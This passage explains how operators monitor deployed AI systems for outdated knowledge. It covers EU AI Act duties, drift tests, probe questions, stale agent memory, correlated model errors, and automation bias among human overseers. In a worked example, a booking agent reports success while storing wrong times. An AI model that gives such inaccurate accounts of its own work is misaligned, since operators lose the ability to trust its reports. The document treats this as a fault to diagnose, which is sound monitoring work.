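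Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024), requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. A July 2026 amendment, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, keeps the requirement for a monitoring plan and gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

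The same amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product laws. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duties as applying to some of these products since 2 August 2026, so the postponement may not cover monitoring for those products.

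### Choosing a method

The best method depends on how soon outcomes arrive and what kind of change the operator expects.

| Outcomes known after | Inputs change, but P(y \| x) stays the same | P(y \| x) changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or days | Weighted martingale, with a regular check of the average prediction | CUSUM if the operator can specify a harmful change, otherwise a martingale |
| Weeks or months | Input and output tests, with ATC as a provisional estimate of accuracy | The same methods as above, but only after the delay |
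| Years, or never | Input and output tests and ATC, with no later confirmation | None of these methods in time |

For the courier in the first row, a CUSUM designed to detect a rise in late vans from 10% to 30% would reach a threshold of 4 a little over 20 trips after the bridge closed. The firm could therefore learn of the problem the same morning.

A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month and learns about defaults after a year is in a much worse position. If borrowers with the same income and credit history become more likely to default, even an ideal test of outcomes can't detect the change for a year. By then, the lender will have made another 12,000 loans using the outdated model.

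## Active checks and diagnosis

The lender has to wait a year to learn about defaults, but many operators can get evidence sooner by asking a system questions with known answers, or by giving it new information or taking away its memory and seeing what changes. This is easiest with language models and agents, because they accept new text. If a model has fixed inputs, as the courier's does, the operator can run a physical test instead, such as sending a van across the river and timing the trip.

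### Probe questions

A probe question is a test question with a known current answer. A useful set covers facts that changed recently and, as controls, similar facts that didn't. For each question, the operator records the current answer, the previous one, the date of the change and a source. The controls should have a previous answer too, such as the predecessor of a council leader who has been in office for eight years.

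Suppose a model answers 20 questions of each kind.

| | Current answer | Previous answer | Another wrong answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently changed | 6 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Unchanged | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model's knowledge of the subject is good, and nearly all its errors on changed facts are answers that used to be right. This is good evidence that its information is outdated. If the 11 errors had been names of people who never held the posts, fabrication would be more likely. If the model had also given the previous answer to many of the unchanged questions, it might just be confusing officeholders with their predecessors.

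Operators should ask the system about changed facts that it needs for its work, such as mileage rates for a payroll assistant. If the changes are spread over two years, the answers also give a rough idea of when the model's knowledge ends.

A model may also get a fact right under one wording and wrong under another. An operator can test each fact in the three ways the STALE benchmark did (a direct question, a prompt with a false premise and an ordinary request) and count it as passed only if the model gets all three right. *TRACE* (2026), a study of memory in multi-agent systems, uses this stricter kind of score. A model that gets 80% of the facts right in each form could get as few as 40% right in all three.

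A small test set can miss a problem. If a model gives no outdated answers to 20 questions about changed facts, its true rate of outdated answers could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

The question set also becomes outdated. Each month, the operator can add questions about a few new changes, check that the controls are still unchanged, and retire questions about changes that every current model knows. Keeping the questions private prevents them from entering a model's training data.

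### Paired tests

To find out why a model answered a probe question wrongly, the operator can run a paired test, giving the model the same task once as usual and once with the new information in the prompt, including its date and source. If the second answer is right, the model probably lacked the information or failed to retrieve it. If the model keeps its old answer, it is discounting the evidence, as Gemini 3 did when Karpathy tried to prove the date to it.

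Any extra text can change an answer, so the operator should also try an unrelated notice of similar length. Another useful control is a notice of a change that never happened. If the model's answers reflect the false notice just as readily, the model may be repeating whatever text it is given.

The operator can analyse the results with McNemar's test, which ignores tasks that had the same result both times. Suppose that of 40 tasks, 12 succeed only with the new information and 2 succeed only without it. If the information made no difference, each of these 14 tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

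### Fresh-instance tests

An agent can have the right information in its prompt and still rely on its past experience instead. To test for this, the operator gives the same task to a fresh instance, a copy of the agent with the same model, tools and instructions but no memory. If the fresh instance does better, outdated experience is the likely cause of the original agent's worse result. Xu and colleagues made this comparison in their calendar tests.

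*When Memory Lies* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on outdated memory. The researchers had each agent build its memory by exploring a grid, then changed some of the squares. Each memory had 64 entries, of which 9% to 14% were outdated on average after the change. The conditions differed only in the memory text and in whether and how the software checked for outdated entries.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) measured the harm from outdated notes in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one example, the prompt contains a current calendar entry that puts a meeting in Room B. The agent has either no note about the meeting, a correct note, an outdated note that gives Room A, or notes for both rooms.

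Without a note, the models chose correctly at least 98% of the time. A plain outdated note lowered accuracy only for the smallest model, which followed it in 19% of cases. The researchers then made the note more convincing, for example by making it look newer than the calendar entry. The largest model followed the most convincing version every time, and the smallest followed it 63% of the time.

A newer date on the outdated note made the two larger models 52 and 56 percentage points more likely to follow it, compared with 26 and 15 points for the smaller ones. A difference of one day was enough to mislead them. The larger models read the dates correctly, so their mistake was to trust the newer note, which is usually sensible. An operator who copies old notes into a new system and gives them today's date could cause the same error.

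Adding each note's date and source improved accuracy in all four models, and settling the conflict before the model saw the notes brought accuracy close to 100%. These models are small, and the calendar entry was text in the prompt rather than the result of a live call, so the figures may not apply to larger agents.

An agent can't do some tasks, such as booking "my usual airline", without its memory. Hu and Ramachandran tested such tasks too, with three options per question. Without memory, the models guessed and were right 35% to 37% of the time. With an outdated note, they were right at most 4% of the time. The better results from the fresh instance, which had no memory, exposed the bad note, but that instance would be a poor replacement for the agent because it was only guessing.

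Both runs must also use the same software. *StaleBench* (2026) warns that a memory mechanism can disappear from a system's default settings between minor releases, with no change in the documented interface. An operator who doesn't record versions could mistake such an update for a change in the world.

### Read-back and independent sources

Read-back, which helped in the calendar tests, checks the result of an action rather than the agent's beliefs. But if the service answers from a temporary copy of the agent's request, the read-back only repeats that request.

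To check a fact, the operator needs a source that would have learned of the change independently. The operator could learn of the bridge closure from a roadworks notice or by calling a driver. Two news sites that reprint the same agency report count as one source.

Asking a second language model is a weaker check, because two models that are both wrong often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such agreement is more common among models that are more accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the overlap expected by chance given their accuracy.

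Models with different designs can agree on an outdated fact, because any model trained before the fact changed is likely to have learned the same old answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between the errors of any two models was 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If three forecasters' errors are equally large and have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

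(1 + 2r) / 3.

The typical error falls by only 8% when r is 0.77, compared with 32% when r is 0.2. But the figure for people comes from other research, and some correlation is unavoidable because the same surprises affect all the models. For example, two perfect forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance make identical errors.

### Agents that run their own checks

Some experimental agents decide for themselves when to check their surroundings. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, describe EnvProbe, in which an agent keeps a list of beliefs, such as whether a door is locked. Before each action, it gives every belief a priority:

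priority = importance to the task + relevance to the next action + time since the last check + uncertainty

Each term runs from 0 to 1. If the highest priority is above a threshold and the agent has checks left, it looks up the true value and makes a new plan. Each check takes a step that the agent could have used for the task.

In simulated tool-use tasks with GPT-4o mini, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals. In tasks about places and objects, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%.

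More accurate beliefs didn't always help the agent complete its tasks. When the researchers removed uncertainty from the formula, the share of correct beliefs in the tool tasks rose to 48.8%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. But an agent that checks only what it is unsure about can't find its confident errors, so if it is confident in six of ten wrong beliefs, it can correct at most four.

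The evidence for EnvProbe is weak in places. Song and Cai claim a large improvement over agents that never check, but the only result they report for such agents is 38.7% on the place-and-object tasks, which is higher than EnvProbe's 34.1%. The two figures may come from different sets of runs. In the tool tasks, the software recorded none of EnvProbe's checks as correcting a wrong belief. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations of the scoring, but the lack of recorded corrections makes the gain on those tasks harder to explain.

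*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent rules it can test, such as "if I hold the blue key, the door opens". The software fixes in advance what would count for or against a rule. The agent may reuse a rule only after it has held in at least two episodes with different objects, and later counterexamples can narrow or retire the rule.

In one set of puzzles, the agent has to find the key to a door and lift a box in the next room within 24 steps. After 20 of the 40 episodes, the correct key changes without notice. The control agent uses the same language model but can't learn rules.

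| Puzzle | Control, before the switch | Control, after | EvoBelief, before | EvoBelief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key only | 48% | 50% | 83% | 78% |
| Box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0% | 0% | 62% | 95% |
| Door must be unlocked, then opened with empty hands | 2% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

Most of the difference between the agents comes from learning the hidden rules in the first place, since the switch hardly affected the control. The best evidence about change is a log of one run, in which the old key failed in episodes 21 and 22, the agent succeeded again in episode 24, and an experiment confirmed the new key in episode 26.

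The experiments averaged about 4 steps per episode. Even so, EvoBelief made fewer calls to the language model than the control (98 versus 178 per episode), because the control kept failing until it ran out of steps. Without experiments, EvoBelief solved the two harder puzzles less than 1% of the time. Requiring a second confirmation before using a rule made almost no difference (70% success with it, 68% without), probably because these puzzles have no random noise.

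Trying the wrong key in a puzzle wastes one step, but Wang and colleagues note that real experiments can be costly or irreversible and would need risk limits or human approval.

### From symptom to cause

The table lists common symptoms, the outdated assumption each one suggests, other possible causes, and a test to tell them apart.

| Symptom | What it suggests | What else could cause it | Test |
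|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong fact | The fact changed after training, or a search returned an old page | Ordinary error, fabrication | Compare the answer with a dated list of past answers, and ask control questions |
| Explanation that dismisses new evidence | One outdated belief supports the whole answer | Reasonable doubt about a poor source | Supply a better, dated source in a paired test |
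| Text that contradicts itself | A mixture of old and new information | Arithmetic error, figures for different periods | Recalculate with the old value and check the dates |
| Forecast errors with the same sign | Return to an old baseline | A bias that was always there, selective reading of extreme cases | Group all cases by forecast, and compare errors before and after the suspected change |
| Low risk scores while events increase | The relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed | Changed users, new recording rules | Compare predicted and actual rates within each group, and check a sample of original records |
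| Sudden jump in alarms | The old threshold no longer fits | Data-pipeline fault such as a change of units, changed users, a real emergency | Compare stored inputs with the original measurements, then examine a random sample of alarms |
| Report of success with a wrong result | An obsolete procedure | Ordinary false report, service failure | Read back the result, and repeat the task with a fresh instance |
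| Machine that repeats an unsuitable movement | A memorised scene or an old physical parameter | Blocked sensor, mechanical fault | Move the target and inspect the sensor data |

Suppose a courier firm's booking agent confirms a van for 3 p.m. and reports success, but a pharmacy complains that the van came at 4 p.m.

One complaint could be an isolated error, so the operator reads back 50 random bookings from that week. Forty are stored an hour late. In a sample of 50 from the previous month, only one is wrong, so the agent's ordinary error rate can't explain the problem. The bookings exist under the numbers the agent gave, which rules out fabrication. Bookings are wrong equally often for old and new customers, so a change in users isn't the cause.

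To look for a data-pipeline fault, the operator follows the pharmacy's booking through the logs. The agent received "3 p.m." and sent 15:00, which the service stored unchanged. But the service now interprets that time as Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and 15:00 UTC is 4 p.m. in Britain in summer.

The operator then has the agent make 20 invented bookings in a test calendar, once with its memory and once without. The agent gets 3 right with memory and 19 without. Sixteen bookings succeed only without memory and none only with it, a split that would happen by chance about once in 33,000 tests. Without memory, the agent reads the current documentation and converts the time, while with memory it copies its earlier calls.

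In a paired test, the agent with memory gets 18 right when the documentation is next to the request, so it can follow the new rule. A probe question would not have revealed the fault. When the operator asks which time zone the service uses, the agent looks it up and correctly answers UTC, but it still sends local time when making a booking.

According to the service's change log, the switch happened on Monday morning, just before the first wrong booking. All 10 correct bookings in the sample came from sessions with an empty memory. The agent's remembered procedure is outdated, and the firm can fix it without retraining the model.

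### When operators trust a wrong output

In that case, a customer noticed the error. Operators may miss such errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the recommendations. These physicians averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

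If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the errors did harm even though consulting it was optional.

A system that has been right for a long time may be especially persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The experiment didn't test whether the early correct suggestions made these drops larger.

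Expressed confidence also affects people, though the direct evidence is limited. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explanations had no effect on their confidence. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but the studies it covers hadn't tested this directly.

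The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when this took extra effort. Putting the date and source next to an answer might therefore help more than a general warning to be careful.

Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that found this reduces over-reliance.

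*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning system with 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues. The trial doesn't show which cue helped. The researchers also inserted the errors on purpose, so the three models were not particularly likely to share them, whereas they might share an outdated fact.

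### When operators ignore alarms

Frequent alarms, especially false or unhelpful ones, can cause alarm fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alarms and respond to them less. This could also affect people who monitor AI systems, because most drift alarms can be false when real shifts are rare.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 396,011 monitor alarms recorded in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. An extra 60 alarms an hour would correspond to a delay of about half a second for high-severity alarms and 12 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to the most serious alarms, but confirming an alarm quickly doesn't mean someone dealt with its cause.

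However, 30 of the 48 studies of hospital wearable alerts reviewed in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored or disabled alarms. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those with fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and compared them at a single point in time, so it can't establish that the alerts caused the difference.

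Most of this research concerns conventional alarms. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study of junior doctors in Australia, suggests that staff might accept AI-based alerts automatically instead of ignoring them. Operators can test for both problems by occasionally inserting a known false alarm and a known missed case into a training exercise and recording how staff respond.

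### Choosing a response

An operator can restrict the system before knowing the cause if the affected cases are easy to identify. The courier could stop promising an hour for river crossings and keep using the model for trips that stay on one bank.

If decisions can't wait, the operator can fall back on a simpler rule, an older system or human judgement. The fallback mustn't depend on the same outdated assumption, as the courier's previous model would. People also need enough time for the extra work, which was the problem with Waymo's remote confirmations.

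Recalibration is a good choice when a model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are too high or too low. It would suit the veterans' risk score but not the courier's model, which gives late and punctual vans the same probability.

When the fault lies in a specific fact, document, memory or physical parameter, updating it is usually the quickest repair. The booking agent needs a corrected memory and the current documentation with each request. The firm also has to correct the bookings the agent has already made.

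Retraining makes sense when a lasting change has affected relationships throughout the model and enough new outcomes are available. Adding a little new data to a lot of old data may barely change the model's predictions. Suppose the courier retrains on 104 weeks of river crossings from before the closure, when 90% were on time, and 4 weeks from after it, when 10% were. If the model can't tell the two periods apart, it will learn an average on-time rate of about 87%. The engineers have to leave out the old crossings, give them less weight or tell the model when the bridge is closed.

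After any repair, the operator should repeat both the test that exposed the fault and the control questions, because a repair can break answers that used to be right. For a temporary change, such as the half-marathon, it is better to restrict the model for the day than to retrain it.
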